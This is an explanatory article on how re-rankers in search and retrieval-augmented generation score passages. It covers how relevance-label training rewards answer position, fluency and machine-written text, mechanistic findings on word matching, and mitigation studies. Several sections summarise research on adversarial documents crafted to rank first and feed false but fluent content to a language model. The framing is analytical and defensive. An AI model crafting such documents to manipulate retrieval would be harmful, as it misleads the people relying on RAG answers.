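# Why re-rankers favour text that looks relevant and authoritative, and how documents can exploit it

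## What a re-ranker does and what its score measures

A re-ranker is a machine-learning model that reorders a short list of documents from a search system, putting the most relevant first. Search engines use re-rankers to decide which results appear at the top of the page. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents that a search has found. RAG systems use re-rankers to choose the few documents the language model will read.

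Re-rankers learn from examples of relevant and irrelevant text to give higher scores to features that distinguish the relevant examples, such as words shared with the query or an answer in the first sentence. These features usually go with relevance, but an author can also add them deliberately to any page, even a worthless one. Researchers have measured how much such additions raise a document's ranking and how well various defences work.

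An invented example makes the problem concrete. Someone types *how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge*. A home cook has written this (the storage time is invented too):

> We always cook more rice than we can eat. I spread the leftovers on a tray to cool fast, then put them in the fridge in a tub with a lid, where they keep for four days.

A recipe site has this:

> How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? Cooked rice keeps for four days. Food safety experts agree on this. Updated September 2026.

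Both passages give the same answer, four days. The plain passage gives it in the last sentence, while the polished one repeats the question, answers it immediately, mentions experts and includes a date. Someone in a hurry may well prefer the polished passage, so a re-ranker that puts it first is not simply wrong. But the experts are unnamed, the date isn't tied to any change that a reader could check, and neither makes the answer more likely to be correct.

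### From the query to the top of the list

The first search must use little computation per document, because it covers the whole collection. A common method is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Another is an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Both methods do most of the document processing before any query arrives.

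A re-ranker has to run afresh for every pair of query and document, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rules it out for the first search and recommends it for lists of 20 to 100 candidates. MS MARCO, a collection used in many experiments in this field, holds 8.8 million web passages. Scoring all of them for one query would take 8.8 million runs of the model, compared with 100 runs for a list of 100 candidates. The first-stage retriever is therefore meant for recall and the re-ranker for precision, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) puts it. The fast search should miss as few relevant passages as possible, and the slow model should put the passages it receives in the right order.

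In experiments, the re-ranker usually receives BM25's top 100 results. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) compares 22 re-ranking methods on such lists. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) tests attacks on re-rankers with them, and *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the resources re-ranking uses on them. After re-ranking, the system shortens the list. In the RAG pipeline of *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), the re-ranker receives 40 candidates and keeps ten, and the language model reads five.

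Both rice passages contain "cooked rice" and "fridge", so BM25 would probably retrieve both. If the home cook had written only about "leftovers", the plain passage might never have reached the re-ranker, which cannot add passages that the first search left out. If the polished passage ranked fifth and the plain one sixth, a language model that takes the top five passages would be given the polished one but not the plain one.

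### One number from two texts

A re-ranker's score is a function s(q,d): a query q and a document d go in, a number comes out, and the system sorts the candidates by that number. The standard design is the cross-encoder. It joins query and passage into one text and runs this through a transformer, a neural network in which each word can affect how the network represents every other word. A marker stands at the start of the text, and the network's vector for that marker, h(q,d), serves as a summary of the pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the last step as

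s(q,d) = w · h(q,d) + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Everything about the passage that affects its rank has to pass through this one sum. There is no separate output for the author's competence or the age of the information. If a mention of experts happens to push h in the direction of w, the score goes up, and nobody can tell from the number alone that this was the reason.

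A re-ranker that scores each passage on its own is *pointwise*. A large language model (LLM) can do this too. The system prompts the LLM to judge whether the passage answers the query, then compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) computes the score as p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)), so probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give a score of 0.75. LLMs can also compare passages with one another, which allows three more designs.

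| Type | What the model sees in one call | What it returns | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The query and one passage | A score | 100 |
| Pairwise | The query and two passages | The more relevant of the two | 4,950 to compare every pair once; fewer with a sorting method |
| Listwise | The query and a batch of passages | The batch in order | Depends on batch size and overlap |
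| Setwise | The query and a small set of passages | The most relevant passage in the set | About 123 for a top ten, with sets of three (Li and colleagues) |

A pairwise system can turn its comparisons into scores by giving a passage one point for each win and half a point for each tie. Listwise systems are limited by how much text a model accepts, so RankGPT, a widely used one, orders one window of passages at a time as it slides the window along the list. A setwise system uses the LLM only to pick the most relevant passage from each set, and a sorting algorithm uses those picks to order the list.

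These differences matter to anyone trying to raise a document's rank. A pointwise score depends only on the query and that document, while pairwise and listwise results also depend on which other documents are in the prompt and their order. Abdallah and colleagues rate sensitivity to input order as low for pointwise methods, medium for pairwise and high for listwise. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Podolak, Perić and colleagues (2025) used this sensitivity by placing the candidate with the better initial rank first and telling the model to choose it whenever the passages seemed equally relevant, so the initial search decided ties. Combined with a sorting method that starts from the initial order, this cut query time by 31% and slightly improved the rankings.

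Cross-encoders and LLM re-rankers differ in size and in how their task is set. MiniLM, a cross-encoder that Tamber and Lin attacked, has 33 million parameters and does only the task it learned from labelled pairs. An LLM re-ranker typically has billions of parameters and can follow instructions in a prompt, though developers often fine-tune these models too. The two types overlap. MonoT5, for example, generates text like an LLM, but it reads one pair at a time and uses the probability of the word "true" as its score, so it functions as a cross-encoder.

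An LLM can also reason in writing before it gives a verdict. In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pointwise re-rankers on written reasoning from DeepSeek's model R1. In one example, the query is whether snow leopards change colour, and the passage describes fur that varies from smoky grey to yellowish tan. The words match well, but R1 reasoned that the colour may vary between animals rather than change in any one of them, and its verdict was "false". On NevIR, a test of how well re-rankers handle negation, the largest Rank1 model scored 70.1%, compared with 50.6% for the 3-billion-parameter MonoT5.

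### Relevance, usefulness, reliability and truth

Both rice passages are topically relevant because they address the query, but their usefulness depends on who is asking. Someone who left rice on the counter all night needs a different warning, and a figure for refrigerated rice won't help them. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) recounts that Cooper distinguished relevance from utility as early as 1971. Labelling usefulness requires evidence about the person, which *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) takes from clicks and the context of the search. A query and passage alone don't contain that evidence.

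Source reliability is how often a publisher gets this kind of claim right. Truth concerns the single claim, which a reliable publisher can still get wrong and an unreliable one can get right. A passage can also become false without becoming less relevant. If the polished passage said "three weeks" instead of "four days", it would still address the query directly and at once. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) targets this gap between relevance and truth with documents that are fluent, on topic and false.

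Relevance labels normally record whether a passage is on topic and answers the query, not whether it is reliable or true. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), whose test sets are standard in the field, grades passages from 0 to 3. Tamber and Lin used a version of this scale for LLM relevance judges, language models that grade passages in place of people. A passage gets a 3 if it is "dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer"; a 2 if it has some answer, perhaps an unclear one or one "hidden amongst extraneous information"; a 1 if it is related but has no answer; and a 0 if it has nothing to do with the query. The grades don't depend on who wrote the text, and the scale doesn't require labellers to check the answer, although a labeller who already knows that three weeks is wrong might refuse to call it the exact answer.

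Presentation can affect the grade through grade 2. The plain passage doesn't give its answer until after the tray and the tub, so a strict labeller could fairly give it a 2 and the polished passage a 3. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) has tighter instructions, which warn that topical similarity, matching keywords and document quality are not the same as relevance. Even so, it defines relevance as information that would satisfy the need behind the query, without mentioning truth.

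### How to measure a ranking, and an attack on one

The same grades serve to evaluate re-rankers. The usual measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places, or nDCG@10. Each passage contributes its grade g, divided by a discount that grows with its place i in the list:

DCG@10 = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 10

The discount is 1 for first place, 1.58 for second and 2 for third. nDCG@10 is the sum divided by the sum for the best possible order. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

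Suppose there are three candidates, with grades 3, 2 and 0. The best order gives 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26. If the re-ranker puts the grade-0 passage first and the other two in the right order, the sum is 0/1 + 3/1.58 + 2/2 = 2.89, and nDCG is 2.89/4.26 = 0.68. Some versions replace g with 2ᵍ − 1, which widens the gap between high and low grades and would give 0.67 here.

Re-ranking improves results by this measure. In tests by Li and colleagues on the TREC test sets of 2019 and 2020, BM25's original order scored 0.493, and one form of setwise re-ranking raised that to an average of 0.667 across nine language models.

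It is less clear that an LLM beats a cross-encoder. On the 2019 set, Abdallah and colleagues measured 75.6 for GPT-4 ranking listwise and 70.5 for monoBERT, a cross-encoder with 340 million parameters. On new queries, with documents from after April 2025, their best listwise model scored 62.7 and a MonoT5 model scored 60.8. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a cross-encoder did better on a mixed benchmark, scoring 0.490 against 0.405 for the better of two listwise LLM settings. In *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026), a cross-encoder with 109 million parameters also beat a 4-billion-parameter LLM on a medical task, but the researchers fine-tuned only the cross-encoder and just improved the LLM's prompt, so the result may be due more to the training than to the type of model. The difference in speed is clearer.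 On the new queries of Abdallah and colleagues, a small cross-encoder took 27 seconds, and a listwise system with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took more than 53 minutes.

All these figures depend on incomplete labels. Nobody has graded all 8.8 million passages for every query, and ungraded passages count as irrelevant by convention. The smallest Rank1 model scored 66.1 on the 2019 set with the original grades, and 78.6 after Weller and colleagues graded the missing passages and reviewed the apparent errors of every model in the comparison. Swapping two passages with equal grades also leaves nDCG unchanged. If both rice passages are graded 3, a re-ranker could favour the polished one every time without lowering its score.

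Attack studies therefore follow a single document. Tamber and Lin report the percentage of trials in which the manipulated passage ranks first (R@1) and the percentage in which it ranks in the top five (R@5). R@1 matters most when people click the top result, and R@5 when a language model reads five passages. Both rates depend on the passage's starting position, since a passage that starts sixth needs a smaller rise than one about another subject. For re-rankers, they measure the passage's rank among the 100 candidates from BM25. In a live system, the attacker would first have to get it into that list.

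### What the attacker controls and knows

The usual attacker is in much the same position as any website owner. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes the realistic case as insert-only access, where the attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot read or delete existing ones. Tamber and Lin allow only one added passage, which is a cautious assumption because more passages would improve the attacker's odds. The attacker cannot change the re-ranker or the rival documents.

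A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which change of wording would raise the score most. A black-box attacker can only send queries and look at the results, which may be limited. In *SentAttack* (2026) the attacker sees a list of ten documents, and in *Led to Mislead* (2026) the attacker sees the order of the documents without their scores, as on a commercial search engine. Early research mostly assumed white-box access, according to *RobustMask* (2025), and later work has moved towards the black-box case. White-box access is still plausible, because many re-rankers are free to download and an attacker who guesses which one a site uses can study a copy.

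Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about the query. To copy a query into a passage, the attacker has to know it or at least its main terms. An attacker who adds unrelated sentences to a passage that already ranks well does not need the exact wording, because the altered passage can still rank for the same queries. The wording of the cooked rice query is easy to guess anyway, because many people probably type nearly the same question and the recipe site has put it in its first line.

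## How training teaches a re-ranker to reward the look of an answer

MS MARCO has long been the standard training set for re-rankers, and its labels affect much of what they reward. It contains about 503,000 training questions that people really asked. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* that annotators saw each question with a list of ten candidate passages, and that a passage counts as relevant if an annotator picked it as containing the answer.

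With only ten candidates per question, most relevant passages never got a label. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists 1.1 relevant passages per question under MS MARCO's own labels. It lists 95.4 for the 2019 TREC questions, which use the same collection but had far more passages graded per question. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a typical question has dozens of good passages without a label.

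Training also needs negatives, which are passages that count as wrong answers. Developers rarely have human judgements for these, so they mostly use passages with no label for the question. *In-batch negatives* are passages labelled relevant to other questions in the same training batch. *Hard negatives* are unlabelled passages that a search system ranks high for the question. Some developers take hard negatives from BM25, and others use the model being trained to find new ones as it improves. Hard negatives usually produce better rankers, because the model has to tell apart passages on the same subject.

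Some hard negatives are good answers that no annotator saw. Suppose an annotator labelled the polished rice passage as relevant, and the home cook's passage was then used as a hard negative. Both give the same answer, four days, so the model can only separate them by something else, such as whether the passage repeats the question or where the answer appears in it.

### What one training step does

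A common training loss is softmax cross-entropy over one positive passage and several negatives:

L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻)) ]

Here s⁺ is the positive's score and sⱼ⁻ is the score of negative j. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the positive among all the passages in the group. The loss falls as the positive's score rises above the others, whatever causes the rise.

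A model with two features illustrates the effect. Its score is w₁ times match plus w₂ times fluency, where match is how well the content fits the query. Training starts from w = (1, 0), so fluency has no influence at first. In the first pair of passages, the positive exceeds the negative by 0.2 in match and by 0.5 in fluency.

The positive leads by 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.2, which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.55. One gradient step of size 1 adds the remaining probability, 0.45, times the feature differences to the weights:

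w = (1, 0) + 0.45 × (0.2, 0.5) ≈ (1.09, 0.23)

Fluency now raises a passage's score by itself. A passage that is 0.5 more fluent than another can match the query 0.1 less well and still score very slightly higher. The weight on fluency grew more than the weight on match only because the two passages differed more in fluency.

One pair does little lasting harm. If the next pair has the same difference in match but its negative is more fluent by 0.5, the weights move to about (1.18, −0.01), which removes the reward for fluency. The reward lasts only if positives are more fluent than negatives on average across the training set.

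Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any scoring function, the best score under this loss is

s*(q,d) = log [ p_pos(d|q) / p_neg(d|q) ] + C(q)

where p_pos and p_neg are the probabilities of meeting document d among the positives and among the negatives for query q. C(q) is the same for every document and doesn't affect the order. They then split the ratio into a part for the passage's content and a part for its surface artefacts, such as fluency. The artefact part drops out only if positives and negatives with the same content have the same artefacts. Suppose that, among passages with equivalent content, 60% of positives are fluent but only 40% of negatives. A fluent passage then gets log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 added to its score, and a clumsy one gets log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.

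The proof doesn't assume a particular kind of model, so it covers both cross-encoders and embedding models trained with this loss. But real models only approximate the optimum, and the proof gives no estimate of how large the artefact part will be in practice.

### Answers near the start of a passage

One early, well-measured example is the position of the answer. Hofstätter and colleagues found that answers in MS MARCO's relevant passages were strongly concentrated near the beginning. They suggest that showing annotators a list of ten candidates may have caused this, by favouring passages that gave their answer early. In an earlier study with some of the same researchers, annotators saw one passage at a time and chose answers evenly from all parts of it.

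To measure the effect on rankers, they cut each passage at a random word and swapped the two parts. If the home cook's passage were cut before "where they keep for four days", it would start with its answer. The swap keeps the words and labels the same but spreads answers about evenly across positions in the passage. A cross-encoder trained on the original passages had an nDCG@10 of 0.432 on the original test set and 0.395 on the rearranged one. An embedding model's score fell from 0.373 to 0.329.

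The cut also breaks sentences, which could lower the score even if the model had no bias towards early answers. In SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which annotators wrote questions about a passage they were given, answers are spread much more evenly through the passages than in MS MARCO. When the researchers cut the test passages in the same way, the score of a cross-encoder trained on SQuAD 2.0 barely fell, from 0.908 to 0.902. Broken sentences therefore probably account for little of the loss on MS MARCO.

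Their remedy is to train on the rearranged passages too. The cross-encoder then scored 0.416 on the original test set and 0.415 on the rearranged one. Its score on the original set fell by 0.016, but that set has the same excess of early answers as the original training data, so the bias may account for part of the earlier, higher score. Training on the rearranged MS MARCO data gave the embedding model, but not the cross-encoder, a slightly better starting point for further training on SQuAD.

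These were small models from 2021, trained with a different loss. When the positive's lead over the negative is too small, that loss, too, increases the weight of any feature that separates the two.

### A preference for machine-written text

Fluency is harder to isolate than answer position, since fluent passages tend to differ from clumsy ones in content too. Machine rewriting keeps the content roughly constant. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), researchers used Llama 2 and ChatGPT to rewrite human-written passages, gave each rewrite the relevance label of its original, and searched both versions together. Neural rankers tended to place the rewrites higher, a preference the researchers called "source bias".

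Huang and colleagues did the most detailed study of where the preference comes from. They tested 13 embedding models, the kind used for the first search, on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine rewrites. Five of the models were trained on large sets of relevance labels such as MS MARCO, five were general-purpose embedding models, and three were unsupervised, meaning trained without relevance labels.

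Their measure, ΔNDSR@5, compares how highly human-written and machine-written passages rank in the top five results, regardless of relevance. Higher places count for more, with the same weights as in nDCG. The measure is the human-written passages' share of the total weight minus the machine-written passages' share, so it runs from −1 (all machine-written) to +1 (all human-written). If human-written passages hold places 1, 3 and 5 and machine-written ones hold places 2 and 4, the result is +0.28.

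For the five models trained on relevance labels, the measure was negative in all 70 model-dataset pairs, and significantly so in 61. Their averages were between about −0.10 and −0.12. The models in the other two groups showed no consistent direction. One general-purpose model, BCE, reached +0.642 on a dataset of climate claims, while another, GTE, mostly favoured machine-written text.

The groups differ in more than their labels, so the researchers also took the three unsupervised models and trained them further on MS MARCO. The results on two of the datasets are typical of what happened:

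| Model | MS MARCO, before | MS MARCO, after | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.280 | +0.012 | −0.273 | −0.004 |
| E5 | +0.094 | −0.044 | −0.091 | −0.019 |
| SimCSE | +0.384 | −0.053 | +0.097 | −0.013 |

Huang and colleagues describe a consistent shift towards machine-written text, but their figures show it in 34 of the 42 combinations. In the other eight, including Contriever and E5 on HotpotQA, the model already favoured machine-written text, and training weakened that preference without reversing it. Training on MS MARCO seems to move models towards a mild preference for machine-written text, whether they started out favouring it more or less than that.

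*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) also supports this reading. It computed nDCG separately for the human-written and machine-written versions, and gave the difference as a percentage of their mean. Trained without relevance labels, Contriever favoured human-written text by 19.9% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and by 17.7% on NQ320K, a set of questions about Wikipedia. After training on MS MARCO, it favoured machine-written text by 25.5% and 22.6%. E5 already favoured machine-written text by 117.2% on SciFact, and training reduced this to 37.7%. Two other models lost most of their accuracy on SciFact during this training, so their shifts are weaker evidence.

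Length explains part of the preference. The machine rewrites were mostly shorter than the originals, and embedding models often favour short passages. Huang and colleagues produced new rewrites that were 3% to 45% longer than the human versions. The bias shrank, often by a lot, but for the models trained on labels, the measure stayed negative in 64 of the 70 combinations.

### What the labels have in common with machine text

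If the training labels cause the preference, relevant passages should differ from the rest in some of the same ways as machine-written passages differ from human-written ones. Huang and colleagues made both comparisons using perplexity and word rarity. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words at each step. They measured each word's rarity by its inverse document frequency, log(N/(1 + df)), where N is the number of passages in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. They then took the median over the words in each passage.

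In MS MARCO, the perplexity of labelled passages was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of unlabelled ones, and their words were slightly rarer, by 0.05 standard deviations. Machine-written passages differed from human-written ones in the same directions, by 0.27 and 0.15. Many unlabelled passages are relevant, so this doesn't cleanly compare relevant with irrelevant text. But it does reflect training, because the negatives come from the unlabelled group.

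Perplexity and word rarity are only very weakly correlated with the scores. Over about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.033 to −0.021 for perplexity and from 0.003 to 0.012 for word rarity. With so many pairs, even tiny correlations are statistically significant. The strongest, −0.033, corresponds to about 0.1% of the variation in scores. An effect that small could still change the order of two passages with nearly equal scores, but perplexity and word rarity cannot be more than a small part of what the models pick up.

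The researchers therefore looked for a broader pattern in the embeddings. For each rewritten passage, they subtracted the vector of the human version from the vector of the machine version, then averaged these differences within each dataset. They did the same for labelled passages and hard negatives from BM25. On most datasets, the two averages had a cosine similarity above 0.108. Random vectors of this size (768 numbers) almost never exceed that value, so chance is unlikely to explain the similarity. Randomly reversing the machine-minus-human differences removed the pattern.

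On average, moving a passage's vector toward machine-written text therefore also moves it toward labelled answers. But in one encyclopedia passage, the rewrite shifted the vector partly the opposite way.

### Other explanations

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers learn to treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance and so favour machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl tested this by attaching a word-prediction layer to the trained retriever and using it to measure perplexity. If the explanation is right, the lower-perplexity version in each pair should usually get the higher relevance score. It did so only about half the time, and in 42.2% of pairs for Contriever on SciFact. This result weakens the perplexity explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the added layer came from the original BERT model and may not fit a retriever that has changed in training.

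*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) suggests another possible cause of source bias, which is that rankers and language models share a transformer design and similar early training. But unsupervised retrievers share that background too, and they have no common preference. Dai and colleagues suggest that machine rewrites have a more focused meaning with less noise, which makes them easier to match to a query. Training could also contribute to this effect, since annotators may pick focused passages too.

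Training data affects whether a retriever prefers human-written or machine-written text, but nobody has fully explained how. Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia, and found a strong preference for machine-written text on all 14 datasets, averaging −0.263. Xion and Nejdl trained four models on NQ320K, a version of the same dataset, and all four favoured human-written text on it. The training and test questions shared one collection, so the models may have learned the human-written passages themselves. When they trained on machine rewrites of that collection instead, Contriever's preference went from 96.4% for human-written text to 49.7% for machine-written text. Developers who train rankers on synthetic passages could therefore strengthen source bias.

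BM25 behaves differently because it has not learned what an answer looks like. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that word-matching methods favoured human-written documents when the queries were written by humans, and machine-written documents when a language model had rephrased the queries. In both cases, the favoured documents used words more like the query's.

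### Reducing the bias

If the difference between positives and negatives causes source bias, choosing more similar negatives should reduce it. Huang, Bi and colleagues trained the same BERT model on MS MARCO with different negatives and averaged the results over the 14 datasets:

| Negatives used in training | ΔNDSR@5 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch negatives only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Hard negatives found by BM25 among passages relevant to other questions | −0.023 | 0.478 |
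| In-batch negatives and one ordinary hard negative | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One ordinary hard negative only | −0.109 | 0.487 |

Training with in-batch negatives left little bias, since every negative was a labelled answer to another query. The second row tests whether hard negatives cause the bias simply by being hard. BM25 still searched for close matches, but only among labelled answers, and the bias stayed just as small. The source of the negatives therefore seems to matter more than their difficulty. However, ranking quality was 0.015 to 0.018 lower than with the standard mixture. The researchers also caution that changing the negatives can change their topics and the number of good answers among them.

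Their other method works on a finished embedding model. It removes from each passage's vector v the part that points in the average machine-minus-human direction n, which has length 1:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

They estimated n from 1,100 pairs of passages, all from datasets other than the one being tested. Removing n left between 13% and 68% of the average bias, depending on the model. The method also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests on passages rewritten by a different language model, Qwen3-32B. On the same five datasets, it left 51.2% of the bias, while the perplexity-based correction of Wang and colleagues left 64.5%. But they don't report how well the models rank passages after the removal. Ranking could get worse, because n overlaps with the direction that separates labelled answers from negatives.

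An earlier remedy from Dai and colleagues adds a penalty of adjustable strength to the training loss when the model favours the machine-written version of a passage.

### Source bias in re-rankers

All the before-and-after experiments above used embedding models, and the evidence for re-rankers is more limited. Dai and colleagues also tested neural re-rankers and report that source bias was more severe in re-ranking than in the first search, so a re-ranker would probably add to a preference in the candidate list. More than 1,000 experiments on the benchmark *Cocktail* (2024) showed a trade-off across neural ranking models between ranking quality and source bias, so the model with the best nDCG may also have a stronger bias.

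Training probably has similar effects on cross-encoders, since the proof about the loss covers them and the cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO lost accuracy when answers moved away from the start. But none of these studies tested this directly by measuring source bias in one cross-encoder before and after training on relevance labels. The vector correction would also need changes, because a cross-encoder has no separate passage vector to correct.

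LLM re-rankers may never have been trained to predict MS MARCO's labels, and their results depend on the model and the prompt. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rate 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, along with both models' rewrites of them, on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked about quality in general, both models rated the rewrites 0.13 to 0.37 points higher than the originals.

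When prompted to rate how suitable a passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 no longer scored human and machine text significantly differently. Llama 2 still did, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Its preference for rewrites fell to 0.16–0.23 points on MS MARCO but rose to 0.44–0.56 on Natural Questions, about twice its level with the general prompt. Both models are now several generations old, so a developer would have to repeat the test on a current LLM re-ranker with the prompt it will actually use.

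## Which features of a passage raise its score

Researchers can find out which features raise a trained re-ranker's scores by tracing how the model computes a score, or by changing one property of a passage and checking whether its score changes. So far, tracing has explained more about words shared by the query and the passage, the oldest signal in search, than about any other feature.

### A word-matching formula inside a neural network

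BM25 adds up one term for each word t in the query:

score(q,d) = Σₜ IDF(t) · f(k + 1) / [ f + k(1 − b + b·|d|/L) ]

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and L is the average length in the collection. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words. The constant k limits the reward for repeating a word, and b sets how much the formula penalises long documents. With k = 1.2, the fraction can never exceed 2.2. In a document of average length, it is 1 for one occurrence, 1.38 for two, 1.57 for three and 1.96 for ten.

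The polished passage about rice contains "rice" twice in 24 words, and the plain one contains it once in 37. BM25 would score the polished passage higher for that word because it uses the word more often and is shorter.

A cross-encoder can learn to compute something close to this formula, even though nobody builds it in. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, found this in a 12-layer MiniLM model trained on MS MARCO, which also counts words of similar meaning as matches.

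Researchers studied the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that control how much information each word takes from every other word. They made pairs of passages that differ by one word, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end. They ran the model on both versions, then copied one head's output from the longer version into the run on the shorter one, while holding the other heads fixed. If the score rose, that head carried information about the extra word. They repeated this from the last layers backwards, a method called path patching, to trace a route from the words to the score.

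The matching happens in 13 heads in the first nine layers. In these heads, a query word attends strongly to copies of itself and mildly to related words, so its total attention to the passage is a soft count of matches. The same heads carried the signal when the extra word was "Toronto" instead of "Quebec". Replacing the outputs of all 13 heads with averages lowered the mean score of passages with an extra query word from 5.1 to −4.4. Disabling so many heads could also damage other computations, so the patching results are better evidence of what these heads do.

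Lu and colleagues tested for saturation by taking five sentences that began with a pronoun and replacing the pronouns one at a time with the query word. In most of the 13 heads, attention to the word rose sharply at its first occurrence and only slightly after that, much as in BM25.

As the researchers lengthened a passage with irrelevant sentences, its relevance score fell, even though attention in the matching heads rose. They conclude that these heads mix information about length with the match count and that the model has learned to separate the two. They didn't isolate the step that turns extra length into a lower score.

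Lu and colleagues found information about word rarity in the model's embedding matrix, a table of vectors, one for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. They split the table into patterns and ordered these by size. The largest pattern gives each entry a number that has a correlation of −0.71 with its IDF, a measure of word rarity. They edited this number for one word of a query. For the query "computer science department number", making "computer" look rarer should raise the score of a document that just repeats "computer". Across their examples, these edits mostly moved the score in the expected direction, though the trend reversed slightly at some edit strengths.

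Four heads in the second-to-last layer combine this information. Three of them attend more to rarer query words, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.88.

As a check, the researchers predicted the model's scores with a linear formula that used only the match counts and rarity values from inside the model. On 12 datasets, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the real scores (about 71% of the variation), compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25. The formula did less well at reproducing the model's ranking quality. Its mean nDCG@10 was 0.451, against 0.510 for the cross-encoder, though a formula fitted to random features already reached 0.350. BM25 scored 0.527, slightly better than the cross-encoder, on these lists of its own top ten results.

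Lu and colleagues' account covers one small model and leaves out its other main components, the layers that process each word's vector separately. The unexplained variation may come from those layers, from non-linear effects or from knowledge the model gained before it was trained to rank.

### When the best passage uses other words

A model that matches meanings should recognise a good passage even when it uses different words from the query. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing six re-rankers with BM25 on Natural Questions (NQ), LitQA2 (questions about biomedical papers) and DRUID (fact-checked claims paired with possible evidence from the web). The table gives the share of queries for which each method ranked a correct passage first.

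| Re-ranker | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Jina base | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| BGE | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

All six re-rankers beat BM25 on NQ, by up to 39 percentage points. On DRUID, the largest gain was 7 points, and Jina base scored just below BM25. Four of the six scored below BM25 on LitQA2, although the researchers think the two GPT models did badly there because of limits on input length.

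The re-rankers' choices on DRUID also resembled BM25's. Cohere's top passage agreed with the labels for 68% of claims and with BM25's scores for 89%, and the other five leaned the same way. DRUID has few passages per claim, so the two methods would often agree by chance. A second measure gives more direct evidence that wording matters. For each query, Hagström and colleagues computed

D = (highest BM25 score among correct passages) − (highest BM25 score among the others)

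Suppose only the home cook's passage in the list gives a storage time, and an advert for storage tubs repeats "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge". If BM25 scores the advert higher, D is negative. All six re-rankers did worse on queries with low values of D. They were good at finding correct passages that shared enough words with the query, but often made mistakes when a distractor shared more.

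Low-D queries may also be harder because many of their correct passages make little sense without the rest of the page, as the researchers found when they read some of these queries. For example, if a system split the home cook's text after the first sentence, the second half would give the four days but never mention rice, so even a careful human reader couldn't tell what keeps that long.

Adding the page title to each passage can supply the missing subject. On NQ, this raised Cohere from 0.65 to 0.77 and Jina turbo from 0.56 to 0.69, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.85. Gains on DRUID were at most 4 points, probably because many of its web titles were missing or wrong. A prompt adapted to fact-checking helped more on DRUID, raising GPT-4o from 0.73 to 0.83. Before this change, GPT-4o agreed with BM25 more often than with the labels, by 10 points. With the adapted prompt, it agreed with the labels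 more often, by 5 points. So at least for this model, reliance on shared words depended partly on how the prompt described the task.

### Fluency, formality and correct answers

Much of the evidence on writing style goes back to *ABNIRML* (2020), in which MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues set out a series of tests for neural rankers. They extended the tests and the range of models in the 2022 version of *ABNIRML*. Every test compares the scores of two texts for the same query, and the researchers found their pairs in three ways:

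- *Measure and match* takes existing passages that agree on one property, such as length, and differ on another, such as the number of query words.
- *Textual manipulation* edits a passage, for instance by shuffling its words.
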